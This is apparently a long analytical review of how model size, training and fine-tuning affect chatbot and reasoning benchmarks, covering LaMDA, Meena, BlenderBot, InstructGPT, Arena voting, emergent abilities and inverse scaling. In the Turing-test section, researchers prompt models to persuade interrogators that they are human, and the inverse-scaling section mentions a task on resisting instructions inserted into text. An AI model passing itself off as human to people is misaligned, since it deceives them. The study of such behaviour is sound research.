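| Informativeness | 12.1 | 21.0 | 3 | 3 |

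Owain Evans, an AI researcher, took a more favourable view of size in his rough reading notes, *Notes on Google's LaMDA paper*. He wrote that, by "naive linear extrapolation", a larger model, though not a hugely larger one, would match the fine-tuning gains in specificity, informativeness and groundedness. The disagreement may arise from whether scores are plotted against the number of parameters or its logarithm. If scores rise linearly with the number itself, PT would match LaMDA's groundedness at about 300 billion parameters, its informativeness at 370 billion and its specificity at 1.3 trillion.

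PT's scores are too noisy to rule out a straight-line relationship with parameter count on these three measures, but the fine-tuned models give good reason to doubt one. If scores rose in a straight line with raw parameter count from LaMDA 2B to LaMDA 137B, sensibleness would rise by half a point between 2 and 8 billion parameters, and groundedness by 0.9 points. They actually rose by 6.2 and 11.6 points. Each added parameter improved scores much less at the upper end than at the lower end, as a logarithmic axis implies. Google's remark holds up well for sensibleness and even better for specificity. Evans is right that size improves groundedness and informativeness much more, although a hundredfold or thousandfold increase in size is still huge.

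### Sampling error, raters and the human baseline

With 1,477 replies and scores near 80 percent, the difference in sensibleness between two models has a standard error of about 1.5 points, which is the typical size of the error from testing these replies and not others. PT's score rises by only 1.1 points from 8 to 137 billion parameters, too little to show that the larger model is more sensible. Its full rise from 2 to 137 billion, 3.6 points, is about 2.4 standard errors and probably real. LaMDA's rise of 10.5 points is more than eight standard errors.

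The standard error of 1.5 points assumes that the replies are independent, which they aren't. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes two corrections. The first compares models question by question, which usually reduces the error because the same questions tend to be hard for both models. The second accounts for clusters of related questions and usually increases the error. LaMDA's quality test needs both, because all the models continued the same 1,477 conversations, which grew out of only 315 opening lines. In the worst case, where conversations with the same opening always succeed or fail together, the standard error would be about 3.2 points. Clustering can matter even more when evaluators sample the same question repeatedly. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing models, reports that correct standard errors can then be more than three times the usual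 ones.

The appendix gives only totals, so readers can't apply either correction. But Adiwardana and colleagues measured how much this test varies by running one Meena model through it seven times, sampling new replies each time. The average of sensibleness and specificity had a standard deviation of 2 points, so two runs of the same model would typically differ by nearly 3 points. That is about as large as PT's whole gain on those two measures between 2 and 137 billion parameters.

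The choice of raters also adds error that testing more replies doesn't remove. If different groups of people rated different models, one strict group could lower a model's score on every measure. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, took 350 conversations from the 8,000 that Google had collected for LaMDA's safety training and had 123 people label every one. They discarded 19 careless raters and found that agreement among the remaining 104 differed between demographic groups. A panel of three is too small to show that kind of disagreement, and Google acknowledged that it hadn't looked for patterns in who disagreed.

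Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, used these ratings to work out how many are enough. They simulated one model whose labels matched the human ones and another with 30 percent of its labels scrambled. They needed 5,000 ratings, with 40 people rating each conversation, to tell the two apart by accuracy. When the simulation ignored that the same people rate many conversations, the p-value (the probability of so large a difference arising by chance) was 0.019 instead of 0.045, which overstated the evidence. LaMDA's safety test had 4,374 ratings per model, with only three for each reply. The simulation concerns labels on deliberately provocative conversations, so it is more relevant to LaMDA's safety scores than to its small talk.

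Google also had crowdworkers write their own replies, with access to search, and had others rate them. LaMDA came close to the human level on quality and exceeded it on interestingness. Google's researchers warn that the human replies may be a weak baseline, because the writers had little training and no incentive to do well. On the same 1,477 conversations, Adiwardana and colleagues had earlier measured people at 94 percent for sensibleness and 69 percent for specificity. The fine-tuned 2-billion-parameter model scores higher on specificity, at 74.8 percent, but that doesn't make it a better conversationalist than a person. People often give a short, general answer because it is enough, while LaMDA's fine-tuning rewarded specificity.

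The conversations used to rate quality have at most three turns before the reply, so a model's quality ratings would not drop if it contradicted itself twenty turns later. Google lists several faults that appear in longer use, such as repeatedly promising to answer a question later or inventing details about the user.

### Size or training, and whether there is a threshold

The three models differ in training as well as size. Google trained them for 501,000, 521,000 and 3 million steps, with 256,000 tokens in each step. That gives about 130 billion tokens for each of the smaller models and 768 billion for the largest. Wei and colleagues list 674 billion for the largest, and Google's estimate of its training compute, 3.55 × 10²³ operations, implies only about 430 billion by the formula C = 6ND. By any of these figures, the largest model was trained on between three and six times as much text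 as the others. Any difference between it and the 8-billion-parameter model could therefore come from its size, its training or both. The extrapolations also attribute to size whatever the extra text contributed.

The comparison between 2 and 8 billion parameters isolates the effect of size much better, because those two models had nearly the same amount of training. For PT, the fourfold increase in size raises sensibleness by 2.5 points and safety by 2.7, each about two standard errors or less, and adds almost nothing to specificity, interestingness or informativeness. For LaMDA, it raises sensibleness by 6.2 points, groundedness by 11.6 and informativeness by 8.4, all more than three standard errors. This is the paper's best evidence that adding parameters by itself improves dialogue, but it comes from one training run at each size, and the networks differ in shape as well as in parameter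 count.

The scores don't show a threshold in the sense of a score that stays near chance and then jumps, because no measure starts at its floor. PT's informativeness comes closest, at 29.2 percent with 2 billion parameters, 29.5 with 8 billion and 41.3 with 137 billion. But the second step covers a 17-fold increase in size and several times more training text, while the first covers only a fourfold increase in size. After adjusting for the unequal size increases on a logarithmic scale, the upward bend is about 1.8 standard errors. With six measures, chance alone would produce at least one bend that large about one time in five.

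The flat stretch also disappears after fine-tuning. LaMDA's informativeness is 41.8, 50.2 and 62.3 percent at the same three sizes, so the 8-billion-parameter model could already do better than the 2-billion one, but PT's way of replying hid this. LaMDA's sensibleness and groundedness instead rise faster per tenfold increase in parameters between 2 and 8 billion than between 8 and 137 billion.

A threshold between 8 and 137 billion parameters remains possible, because the paper reports no ratings in that range. Wei and colleagues list thirteen LaMDA models, from 2.1 million to 137 billion parameters, including one with 29 billion and one with 69 billion that could have been used to look for a threshold. The 29-billion-parameter model was trained on 132 billion tokens, the same number as the 8-billion one, so rating its replies would have extended the clean comparison from a fourfold range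 of sizes to a fourteenfold one.

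## Ratings of conversation in other models, 2020 to 2026

LaMDA's ratings rose modestly with size and much more with fine-tuning, but they come from one company's tests of short chats. Other teams have assessed chatbots with methods ranging from side-by-side votes to Turing tests, and in those assessments too, fine-tuning or prompting usually makes more difference than size. But much of this evidence concerns how much people like a reply, which doesn't consistently reflect what a model can do.

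### Meena: ratings follow loss

Meena, Google's chatbot before LaMDA, had 2.6 billion parameters and was trained on 40 billion words of social media conversation. Adiwardana and colleagues compared each version's perplexity with its SSA, the average of its sensibleness and specificity scores. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so a model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Perplexity accounted for 93 percent of the variance in SSA when crowdworkers chatted freely with each version, and 94 percent on the fixed test conversations that Google later reused for LaMDA.

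This is strong evidence about loss but much weaker evidence about size, because the versions differed in architecture, training steps and training method as well as number of layers. For example, the team trained two kinds of network for the same number of steps, each as large as the chips' memory allowed, and one reached a perplexity of 10.2 while the other reached 10.7. The correlation gives no reason to prefer adding parameters to other ways of lowering the loss.

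Some of Meena's improvement came without changing the network. Choosing the most likely of 20 candidate replies, rather than generating only one, added about 10 points to its SSA score. Limiting each token choice to the 40 most likely tokens then raised the score from 72 to 74 percent, and a rule against repeating earlier turns raised it to 79 percent, compared with 86 percent for people.

The basic version of Meena scored 72 percent, while LaMDA's 137-billion-parameter PT model, about fifty times as large, has an SSA of 65 percent on the same test conversations. The raters and their instructions differed, which could explain some of the gap. Meena also learned only from conversation, and it went through its training text 164 times, for a total of about 10 trillion tokens. By C = 6ND, that is at most 1.6 × 10²³ operations, a little under half of Google's estimate for LaMDA, so the two models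 are far closer in training compute than in parameters.

### BlenderBot: better prediction without better ratings

Facebook's BlenderBot provides a cleaner test of size. In *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot*, Roller, Dinan and colleagues (2020) trained models with 2.7 and 9.4 billion parameters on the same data, both for 200,000 steps of about 500,000 tokens each. They fine-tuned these two models and an older 90-million-parameter model on conversations that crowdworkers had written to show personality, knowledge and empathy.

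Crowdworkers then held 100 conversations of at least 14 turns with each model. Other crowdworkers read pairs of complete conversations and chose which speaker they would prefer to talk to for a long time and which sounded more human. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each model won.

| Model | More engaging than Meena | More human than Meena | More engaging than a person |
|---|---|---|---|
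| 90 million, fine-tuned | 61 | 59 | 42 |
| 2.7 billion, pre-trained only | 53 | 56 | 36 |
| 2.7 billion, fine-tuned, no minimum reply length | 50 | 46 | 21 |
| 2.7 billion, fine-tuned | 75 | 65 | 49 |
| 9.4 billion, fine-tuned | 67 | 66 | 45 |

The 9.4-billion-parameter model had the lower perplexity (12.2 against 13.3), but raters found it less engaging. In a direct comparison, the smaller model won 56 percent of the time. If that test used about 140 comparisons, like many of the team's other tests, the result is within 1.5 standard errors of a tie. The safe reading is that more than tripling the parameters brought no visible gain in engagement. The fine-tuned 90-million-parameter model did slightly better in every column than the pre-trained model thirty times its size, a result similar to LaMDA's.

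Reply length mattered more than either. Forcing replies to be at least 20 tokens long raised the 2.7-billion-parameter model's win rate against Meena from 50 to 75 percent. *LEGOEval* (2021), which describes a toolkit for running such evaluations, repeated the comparison with new raters and got 72 percent.

Roller and colleagues didn't believe their chatbot conversed as well as people, even though it won 49 percent of comparisons with human conversation. The test chats began with "Hi!" and stayed on shallow topics, so factual errors rarely came up, although the researchers could easily provoke them. A version that looked things up in Wikipedia scored no better. A larger model has little chance to benefit from knowing more in a test that doesn't reward knowledge.

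### InstructGPT: a small model that raters preferred

The best-known case of fine-tuning outweighing size is OpenAI's InstructGPT. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) began with GPT-3 models of 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. About 40 contractors wrote model answers for the first round of fine-tuning. They then ranked four to nine answers to each of many other prompts, and the team trained a separate reward model on these rankings to score answers. The difference between two answers' scores is the predicted log-odds that a person would prefer the first. Finally, the team used reinforcement learning to adjust each GPT-3 model to produce answers that the reward model scored highly.

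Contractors preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which has about 135 times as many parameters. A second group of contractors, who had produced none of the training data, preferred InstructGPT about as often. When both models had 175 billion parameters, contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers in 85 percent of comparisons.

Part of that gap is a matter of elicitation. GPT-3 had learned to continue text, and a bare instruction doesn't always lead it to answer. When the team gave GPT-3 a prompt with worked examples, InstructGPT's win rate at 175 billion parameters fell from 85 to 71 percent. In log-odds, this is a fall from 1.73 to 0.90, so a good prompt closed about half the gap without changing a single parameter. (The 1.3-billion-parameter model still won against the prompted GPT-3.)

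The 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT was popular with raters, but it did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Fine-tuning did improve truthfulness at the larger sizes. The small model's training also relied on scores from a larger, 6-billion-parameter reward model. Its ratings only partly reflect conversation, since chat made up 8.4 percent of the prompts and writing tasks made up 45.6 percent.

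### Passing for human

In the standard Turing test, an interrogator exchanges messages with a person and a machine and decides which is the person. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) analysed 1,023 of these games, each lasting up to five minutes. They first circulated the results in 2025. The players were 126 undergraduates and 158 online workers. Some models had only a minimal prompt, which gave background information and told them to convince the interrogator that they were human. Others were also told to adopt the persona of an introverted young person who uses slang and knows internet culture.

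With the persona, interrogators picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the real person 73 percent of the time. Without it, they did so 36 percent of the time. For Meta's LLaMa-3.1, which has 405 billion parameters, the figures were 56 and 38 percent. The persona raised GPT-4.5's score by 37 points and LLaMa's by 18. GPT-4.5 scored 17 points higher than LLaMa with the persona. Without it, GPT-4.5 scored 2 points lower, a difference well within sampling error. GPT-4o without a persona scored 21 percent, about the same as ELIZA, a rule-based program from the 1960s, which scored 23.

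GPT-4.5 may have made better use of the persona because it was the more capable model. But OpenAI hasn't published its parameter count, and the main experiment included no small language model, so nobody can attribute its lead to size. In a later round of 15-minute games, GPT-5 won 59 percent and LLaMa 56 percent, a statistical tie.

*A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, 2025) set no time limit, and only one participant mistook GPT-4 for a person. Temtsin suggests that short time limits explain earlier passes. The 15-minute games make that less likely, and the choice of model or prompt could equally explain the difference. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that a model passed in Finnish using a role prompt it generated, so a persona written by researchers doesn't seem essential.

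The interrogators made small talk in 61 percent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 percent. Not knowing something was among the most reliable signs that a witness was human, so extra knowledge can count against a machine. Jones and Bergen suggest that the test measures humanlikeness more directly than intelligence, and their data support this.

### What a preference vote measures

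Public rankings of chatbots now often rest on votes. On Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, a visitor enters a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad". The site reveals the names afterwards. It turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, which applies the same idea as InstructGPT's reward model to whole chatbots. If one model's rating is d points above another's, its expected share of the votes between them is

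1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

so a lead of 100 points means winning 64 percent.

Voters tend to prefer longer answers with more formatting. Since May 2025, Arena's default ranking has corrected for this, according to *RSI Arena* (2026). The correction estimates how much length, headers, lists and bold text affect the vote, then rates the models as if their answers had the same style.

How much to correct ratings for length is unclear, because a longer answer may win by being more useful. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analyses about 137,000 votes on 116 models from a French government-backed arena, and finds that bold text and varied vocabulary are the most stable correlates of winning. It also notes that Arena's original analysis couldn't determine whether style was a bias or a sign of quality. The BlenderBot experiment is better evidence of cause and effect, because the researchers changed the minimum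 reply length without changing the network.

Judges don't always prefer longer replies, though. In *SocialArena* (2026), which tests role-play, replies are short and judges must justify every choice. The longer reply won only 51 percent of the time.

Companies can also inflate their ratings by choosing which results to publish. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that Arena let a few favoured companies, including Meta and Google, test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score of the one they preferred. In its simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points, enough to make one of two equally good models look likely to win 64 percent of the votes between them. LaMDA's hand-picked transcripts had the same selection problem. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) shows that even without such selection, removing three votes in every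 100,000 can change the order at the top when the contest is close.

*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), a sceptical essay, concludes that these leaderboards measure how persuasive typical users find the answers, not performance in long tasks with real consequences. The essay is right about long tasks, since most votes follow a brief exchange. But it goes too far in saying that votes measure persuasiveness, because people who ask for a recipe or a piece of code can often tell whether they got what they needed. Votes are informative when the voter can check the answer, but they are much weaker evidence about errors the voter can't see, and a small but well-tuned model is likely to be overrated in those cases.

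### Longer conversations, and where size still matters

A model that answers single questions well may still do poorly in a long conversation. *TurnWise* (2026) compares a model's answer in a conversation with its own answer to an equivalent single message, and finds that multi-turn ability is a distinct skill. *MT-PingEval* (2026) has models cooperate in games where each player holds information that the other lacks. In the image-choosing games, every model did worse when it had more turns with fewer tokens in each. In another game, with 16 turns, a program that proposed records at random beat every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro.

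Shekkizhar, Cosentino and Earle (2026), in *Beyond the Assistant Turn*, tested whether size had an effect within one model family, Alibaba's Qwen3.5. They had each model answer a question and then write the user's next message. Another language model judged whether that message was a genuine follow-up, one that reacted to something specific in the conversation. When the models always chose the likeliest next token, almost none of their messages were judged genuine. The table gives the results for freer sampling, alongside each model's accuracy on school maths problems (all in percent).

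| Total parameters | Maths accuracy | Follow-ups, maths | Follow-ups, instructions | Follow-ups, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 41.6 | 13.7 | 27.7 | 16.2 |
| 2 billion | 62.2 | 4.7 | 21.7 | 7.6 |
| 4 billion | 86.5 | 9.0 | 25.0 | 8.6 |
| 9 billion | 89.5 | 7.7 | 36.0 | 19.7 |
| 27 billion | 95.8 | 22.0 | 30.7 | 35.9 |
| 35 billion (3 active) | 95.8 | 5.5 | 13.3 | 2.5 |
| 122 billion (10 active) | 95.9 | 3.3 | 25.3 | 3.5 |
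| 397 billion (17 active) | 96.8 | 18.0 | 43.7 | 12.1 |

Maths accuracy rises at almost every step, while the follow-up rates rise and fall. Shekkizhar and colleagues conclude that this skill doesn't scale with size. That is true of total parameters, whose rank correlation with the three follow-up rates is 0.00, 0.29 and −0.24 (1 means the orderings match exactly). But the last three models are mixtures of experts, and ranking all eight models by active parameters gives 0.38, 0.60 and 0.36. With so few models, none of these correlations is statistically distinguishable from zero, so a moderate effect of size remains possible.

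Fine-tuning had a much clearer effect. The team trained the 2-billion-parameter model on about 5,000 examples of collaborative conversation. Even when it always chose the most likely token, its follow-up rate on the instruction test rose from 1 to 48 percent, compared with 9.7 percent for the largest model. Its maths accuracy fell from 63 to 40 percent. A version trained with reinforcement learning kept its maths ability, but its follow-up rate reached only 10 percent. The test is odd because chatbots don't normally write the user's side of a conversation, and a model could do this badly and still reply well.

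Other parts of conversation do seem to depend on size. LaMDA's groundedness scores suggest that factual accuracy does. Consistency over several turns may too, but the evidence is two informal observations. Roller and colleagues noticed fewer contradictions in their larger models, and Adiwardana and colleagues found the 345-million-parameter version of another chatbot, DialoGPT, noticeably worse over several turns than the 762-million-parameter version, although the smaller one had done better in earlier tests of single replies.

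The advantage of larger models shows most clearly in acting on a correction. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) asked models to revise a sentence containing offensive words, using written feedback. GPT-3 models with roughly 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters succeeded 1.0, 1.1, 8.7 and 38.5 percent of the time. The InstructGPT models scored 1.6, 2.5, 5.4 and 35.6 percent, so fine-tuning on human preferences barely helped. Contractors had preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the largest GPT-3, but on this task the largest GPT-3 succeeded about fifteen times as often as an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters.

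## Reasoning and instruction tests across model sizes

Ratings of conversation reflect both what a model can do and what people like to read. Tests with a right answer largely avoid this problem. In 2021 and 2022, Google researchers ran several such tests on LaMDA models, mostly at five sizes: about 420 million, 2 billion, 8 billion, 68 billion and 137 billion parameters. These tests supplied much of the early evidence for thresholds.

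As in the dialogue ratings, the largest models were also trained on more text. The 68-billion-parameter model was trained on more than twice as many tokens as the 8-billion-parameter one, according to Wei and colleagues, so it used about 18 times as much training compute. The five-size comparisons did not include the 29-billion-parameter model, which would have fallen between these two.

### Writing short programs

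For *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (2021), Austin, Odena and colleagues had crowdworkers write 974 small Python problems, such as removing all the spaces from a string. Each problem came with a short description and three tests. The team gave 500 of these problems, along with a few solved examples, to models with between 244 million and 137 billion parameters. Each model wrote 80 programs per problem, and a problem counted as solved if at least one passed all three tests.

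Scores rose almost linearly with the logarithm of model size, with no threshold, and reached 59.6 percent for the largest model. Fine-tuning on 374 other problems added about 10 points at most sizes.

The scoring rule helps explain why the rise was so steady. If each program works with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of 80 works is 1 − (1 − p)⁸⁰. That is 8 percent when p is 0.1 percent, 55 percent when p is 1 percent, and 98 percent when p is 5 percent. The rule therefore counts rare successes that a test with one attempt would usually miss. Austin and colleagues found that the share of all programs that worked rose less predictably.

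They later edited some of the problems to clarify them and correct faulty tests. The table compares results on 100 problems before and after editing, in percent.

| Parameters | Problems solved, original | Problems solved, edited | Programs that worked, original | Programs that worked, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 35 | 45 | 4.5 | 7.4 |
| 68 billion | 48 | 61 | 8.0 | 13.0 |
| 137 billion | 63 | 79 | 20.8 | 31.9 |

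The share of working programs more than doubled between 68 and 137 billion parameters. But editing the problems raised the number solved about as much as using a larger model did. The 68-billion-parameter model solved 61 percent of the edited problems, while the largest model solved 63 percent of the originals.

Writing code was also a different skill from predicting its output. When the team gave the largest model a program and an input and asked for the output, it was right at most 29 percent of the time with any prompt they tried.

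### Instruction tuning

FLAN is a version of LaMDA's 137-billion-parameter pre-trained model that Google fine-tuned to follow written instructions. For *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021), Wei, Bosma and colleagues wrote ten instruction templates for each of 62 existing datasets. They sorted the datasets into twelve types, such as translation and reading comprehension, and left the type being tested out of the fine-tuning, so the scores show whether following instructions carries over to a new kind of task. With no examples in the prompt, FLAN beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets.

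The team repeated the fine-tuning at all five model sizes. Performance on unseen tasks improved substantially for the models with 68 and 137 billion parameters but got worse for those with 8 billion or fewer. Wei, Bosma and colleagues suggest that learning roughly 40 tasks may use up a small model's whole capacity, leaving none for new tasks.

They didn't test that explanation, and evidence against it soon appeared. According to Wei and colleagues, another team induced similar behaviour in an 11-billion-parameter model with an encoder–decoder design, in which one part of the network processes the prompt and another generates the answer. That model is only slightly larger than the one FLAN's method had harmed, so a shortage of parameters is unlikely to be the main reason for the harm. LaMDA's dialogue fine-tuning had also improved its 2-billion-parameter model, although raters judged that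 model on the same qualities it was fine-tuned for.

### Chain-of-thought prompting

In chain-of-thought prompting, the examples in the prompt show the steps leading to each answer. If a man has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3, an ordinary example gives only the answer, 11, while a chain-of-thought example also shows that 2 cans of 3 make 6 and that 5 + 6 = 11. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) compared the two methods in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, without changing any model's parameters.

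The table gives some of their results, in percent. GSM8K is a set of school maths word problems. The sports test asks whether a sentence about sport is plausible, and the coin test asks whether a coin is still heads up after some people flip it and others don't. Guessing scores about 50 percent on the sports and coin tests.

| Model | GSM8K, answer only | GSM8K, with steps | Sports, answer only | Sports, with steps | Coin, with steps |
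|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA, 420 million | 2.6 | 0.4 | 50.0 | 49.7 | 49.6 |
| LaMDA, 2 billion | 3.6 | 1.9 | 49.3 | 57.5 | 55.3 |
| LaMDA, 8 billion | 3.2 | 1.6 | 50.0 | 52.1 | 55.5 |
| LaMDA, 68 billion | 5.7 | 8.2 | 55.2 | 77.5 | 83.2 |
| LaMDA, 137 billion | 6.5 | 14.3 | 59.5 | 85.8 | 99.6 |
| PaLM, 8 billion | 4.9 | 4.1 | 55.1 | 75.2 | 74.4 |
| PaLM, 62 billion | 9.6 | 29.9 | 72.1 | 93.6 | 96.8 |
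| PaLM, 540 billion | 17.9 | 56.9 | 80.5 | 95.4 | 100.0 |

Wei, Wang and colleagues conclude that writing out reasoning steps helps only in models with around 100 billion parameters. This is roughly true of LaMDA on maths, but it is too strong as a general rule. The method tripled the 62-billion-parameter PaLM's score on GSM8K. It also raised the 8-billion-parameter PaLM's score on the sports test by 20 points, compared with only 2 points for the LaMDA model of the same size. A likely reason for this difference is that the 8-billion-parameter PaLM was trained on about six times as many tokens as that LaMDA model.

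The harm to small models may also be less serious than it looks. AQuA's algebra problems have five options, so guessing scores 20 percent. Asking for steps lowered the 420-million-parameter LaMDA's score from 23.5 to 8.3 percent. That is far below guessing, so many of its replies probably contained no valid choice. Wei, Wang and colleagues did notice that small models often repeated themselves or never reached a final answer.

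The largest LaMDA scored 6.4 percent on GSM8K when it wrote a row of dots before answering, about the same as with no steps, so longer output alone doesn't explain why writing out reasoning helps large models. It scored 6.1 percent when the reasoning came after the answer. Wei and colleagues suggest that a task with many sequential steps may need a network with at least that many layers. One possible explanation for the benefit is therefore that writing the steps down lets the model use its intermediate results, so it needs fewer layers.

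Models of similar size also scored very differently. An OpenAI model that presumably had 175 billion parameters scored 46.9 percent on GSM8K when it reasoned in steps, more than three times the score of the largest LaMDA model.

### BIG-bench and the measurement of jumps

BIG-bench is a collection of 204 tasks that 450 contributors assembled to test language models. One contributor's thesis, *Artificial Scientific Discovery* (2024), summarises the results for models ranging from millions to hundreds of billions of parameters. Tasks that depend on knowledge or memory improved gradually and predictably. Sudden improvements were typical of tasks with several steps, or with brittle metrics that give no credit for a nearly correct answer. (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo blame the choice of metric for most of these jumps.)

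The BIG-bench team defined two measures to tell steady and sudden improvement apart, which *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) sets out. Put the models in order of size and take the change in score from each one to the next. Let I be the highest score minus the lowest, with a minus sign if the highest score belongs to a smaller model than the lowest. Then

linearity = I / √(mean of the squared changes),

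breakthroughness = I / √(median of the squared changes).

One large jump in a task's score raises the mean a lot but barely affects the median, so the task gets low linearity and high breakthroughness.

GPT-3's scores on two-digit addition with fifty examples illustrate both measures. From the smallest of the eight models to the largest, the scores are 2.0, 4.1, 3.5, 4.5, 8.9, 11.9, 55.5 and 100, so I is 98. The root mean square change between sizes is 23.7, so linearity is 98/23.7, or 4.1. The root median square change is 3.0, so breakthroughness is 98/3.0, or 33. Eight evenly spaced scores would get 7 on both measures.

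These formulas use only the order of the model sizes, so the result depends on which models a company happened to train. With only the 1.3-, 13- and 175-billion-parameter models, addition gets 2.0 on both measures, the same as a straight line through three points. Breakthroughness also ignores how large the jump is. If eight models scored 25.0, 25.1, 24.9, 25.0, 25.1, 25.0, 25.0 and 28.0 on a four-option test, breakthroughness would be 31, almost as high as for addition, although the best model would be only three points above guessing. A high value is a reason to look at the scores, but it doesn't prove that an ability has appeared.

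*Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) plots accuracy on BIG-bench tasks against perplexity on held-out text instead of model size. Accuracy rose gradually as perplexity fell on 12 tasks with steady improvement, but rose steeply on 6 breakthrough tasks once perplexity dropped below 8. Models of different sizes had similar accuracy at the same perplexity, which suggests that size matters mainly because larger models predict text better. If so, a smaller model that reached the same perplexity through longer training should show the same jump in accuracy.

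### The 2022 list of emergent abilities

Wei and colleagues listed results like these, along with the smallest scale at which each ability had appeared. Four of the entries come from LaMDA models or FLAN.

| Ability | Parameters | Training compute, operations |
|---|---|---|
| Eight-digit addition, after fine-tuning to write out the working | 40 million | 8.9 × 10¹⁹ |
| Following instructions on unseen tasks, after fine-tuning (FLAN) | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ |
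| Maths word problems with chain-of-thought prompting | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| Self-consistency (taking the most common answer from many chains of thought) | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ |

These scales span a factor of 1,700, so LaMDA's reasoning abilities did not all appear at one size. The repeated figure of 68 billion parameters is also imprecise, because FLAN and the chain-of-thought study tested no models between 8 and 68 billion. Their thresholds could lie anywhere in that range.

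The list also draws on BIG-bench, including a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. LaMDA's scores on this test stayed near zero until 68 billion parameters, while GPT-3's rose at 13 billion. Training compute at those points also differed, at about 10²³ operations for LaMDA and 2 × 10²² for GPT-3, so the two models share no common threshold in either parameter count or compute.

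Scores on MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, show a similar spread. Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, and Gopher, with 280 billion, both scored well above chance, while the 7-billion-parameter version of each scored no better than chance. Because the two large models used similar training compute, compute fits these results better than parameter count does.

To see how common emergence was, two of the researchers sorted 210 BIG-bench tasks by inspecting their results. They judged that 58 improved smoothly and 67 were emergent, of which 25 emerged with LaMDA or GPT-3 and 42 only with PaLM. On another 45, no model beat chance. The remaining 40 fitted none of these groups, including 5 on which performance got worse with scale. Emergence was therefore common but not the rule, even among tasks that contributors had chosen to be hard. No type of task stood out as especially prone to jumps.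 The sorting required judgement about what counts as "near chance".

Word in Context, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, has the highest threshold on the list. GPT-3 failed it at 175 billion parameters, and Brown and colleagues suggested that the model's architecture or training objective might be the cause. PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion parameters without the changes they had proposed, so GPT-3's failure did not reflect a limit of this kind of network.

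### Tasks where larger models did worse

Scores on some tasks fall as models grow. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes a public contest to find such tasks. Entrants submitted at least 300 examples of a task along with results from GPT-3 models, and the organisers checked the trend on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind. They received 99 submissions and awarded 11 third prizes, but judged no entry strong enough for a second prize or the grand prize.

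The winning tasks are easy for people, who agreed with the intended answers at least 98 percent of the time. McKenzie and colleagues identify four likely causes of failure:

- Memorised text can override the prompt. Told to repeat a sentence containing a typo, larger models more often corrected it.
- Models can imitate faulty reasoning in their training text, for example by failing to infer that P is false when P implies Q and Q is false.
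- An easier task can distract from the real one. Adding "not" to a question reverses the correct answer, but a model may still answer the original.
- Correct examples can mislead. In a task called Hindsight Neglect, the model must decide whether a bet was worth taking, given the odds. In every example, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, good bets win and bad bets lose. The final question breaks this pattern, and a model that has learned to judge by the outcome gets it wrong.

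Several of these trends reversed at larger sizes. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) gave the 11 tasks to PaLM models with 1, 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. The largest took about five times as much compute to train as any model in the contest. As model size increased, scores kept falling on four tasks, fell and then rose on six, and rose throughout on one. The team tentatively suggests that small models can do neither the real task nor the distracting one, medium-sized models can do the distracting one, and large models can ignore it.

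Those reversals were often only partial, and on several tasks the 540-billion-parameter model still did no better than the 1-billion-parameter one. But a single worked example stopped the steady decline on the remaining four tasks, and having the model write out its steps made performance on the modus tollens task (the one about P and Q) almost perfect at every size. Trends can also reverse for the worse. McKenzie and colleagues found that scores on a task about ignoring instructions inserted into the text improved at first as model size increased, then declined.

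Some newer large models still do worse than smaller ones on certain problems. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) finds 115 such problems, which make up between 3.9 and 11.3 percent of each benchmark. On these, Llama models with 2 to 13 billion parameters score 48 to 68 percent, and those with 70 to 405 billion score 41 to 54 percent. The gap is large partly because the researchers picked out problems that larger models got wrong. The paper also reports that limiting the length of answers can reverse the ranking. If a large model does better when told to be brief, its original failure came at least partly from how it answered.

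On some tasks, accuracy also falls as models use more computation to reason before they answer, according to *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025).

### Ability, or guessing what the tester wants

The blogger nostalgebraist (2021), in *larger language models may disappoint you*, objected to measuring ability by prompting at all. A pre-trained language model learns to continue text, including text by people who make mistakes, so its best prediction often reproduces those mistakes. A prompt therefore tests both whether the model can do the task and whether it can infer that the prompt calls for a correct answer.

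Prompting underestimates what a model of any given size can do, because the model also has to guess which task is meant. It also exaggerates how fast ability grows with size, because larger models are better at guessing the task. A higher score may therefore reflect better guessing, though people tend to attribute it to improvement at the task itself.

Nostalgebraist compares fine-tuning to putting food at the end of a maze. It gives the model a direct signal about what is wanted, so it should bring out an ability the model already has. After fine-tuning, BERT-Large, which is 500 times smaller than GPT-3, did about as well on most of the tasks in the GPT-3 paper as GPT-3 did with prompting.

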